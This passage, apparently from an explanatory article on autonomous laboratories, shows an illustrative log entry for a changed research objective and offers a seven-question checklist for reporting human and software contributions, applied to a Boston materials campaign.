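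For the conductive films, the entry for the change of objective might look like this. The times, the names and the software's next choice are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | After film 5, 14:10 on 3 March; the loop paused for 40 minutes |
| Kind | Objective; the aim stayed the same |
| Change | From conductivity to conductivity multiplied by covered fraction |
| Reason | The probe does not detect cracks |
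| Information seen | Scores and photographs of films 1 to 5 |
| People or agents responsible | Ana noticed the cracks, an agent drafted the formula, and Ben approved it |
| Next choice under the old objective | A film dried at a still higher temperature |

The last field is easy to fill in, because the software can save the next few experiments it would have run without the change. The laboratory can later make one or two of those films to check whether the old search was heading in the wrong direction.

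Teams should write down the reason for a decision when they make it. Luthra and colleagues cite an attempt to reconstruct microscope operators' decisions from session logs. The attempt could not fully recover the operators' reasons.

Software can make such a record hard to avoid. In MatHarness, people can't edit files directly or steer the agents off the record, so the system logs every intervention. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a related design for a chemical analysis instrument. Researchers approve a campaign's limits, and an agent chooses measurements within those limits but can't change them. Laboratory software checks and logs each of the agent's requests. A team that copies this design should log the researchers' changes just as carefully.

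Routine refills don't each need such a detailed entry. Volk and Abolhasani recommend reporting how long a platform ran with and without assistance. One of their reactors could run for a month but needed a fresh chemical every two days, so its unassisted lifetime was two days. Reporting these times is more informative than counting 15 refills.

### A checklist, applied to the Boston campaign

No journal or funder yet seems to require authors to report changes of objective. In its project *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes autonomous experimentation as including human intuition and creativity to guide campaigns. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that every scientific claim carry a machine-readable record that separates human contributions from machine ones. Such a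 record should include any rewritten objective, although the proposal doesn't mention one specifically. The paper also recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific importance.

In the meantime, a team can answer seven questions in its methods section:

1. Who ran and repaired the equipment, and how long did it run unassisted?
2. How many experiments did software choose, and how many did people choose?
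3. What was each version of the objective, and which experiments did it guide?
4. Why did each version change, what had people seen, and who noticed, proposed and decided?
5. Who decided which results to exclude, and by what rule?
6. Did the machines wait for people?
7. If the paper gives an autonomy level, which scale does it use, and does the level describe the platform or the campaign?

Most of these questions can be answered from the Boston record. Snapp and colleagues write that robots and printers ran the experiments "with minimal human intervention", but that phrase could cover anything from a weekly refill to a daily repair. People chose 730 of the 13,250 valid experiments, or 5.5%. Software chose the rest, using rules that people wrote and often changed.

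The answers about the objective are less complete. The paper dates and explains the main change well, but credits it to the researchers as a group. The other versions of the objective appear only in the supplementary material.

Nearly half the experiments, 12,137 of 25,387, gave no valid data, so the quality checks strongly influenced what the software could learn. The machines did not wait for people to adjust settings. Wu and colleagues later gave the platform its Level IV rating.

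The team's own description of the work changed between versions of the paper. The 2023 version has the title *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures*. A year later, Snapp and colleagues credited the discovery to a "self-driving lab-human partnership", which fits the record better. "Autonomous" is a fair word for how the laboratory chose and tested most of its shells, but not for the discovery as a whole. A sentence that the record supports would be:

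> Software chose 12,520 of the 13,250 valid experiments, and robots made and tested the shells. Researchers set the goal, revised it during the campaign, and changed the equipment, the model and the range of designs in response to results.
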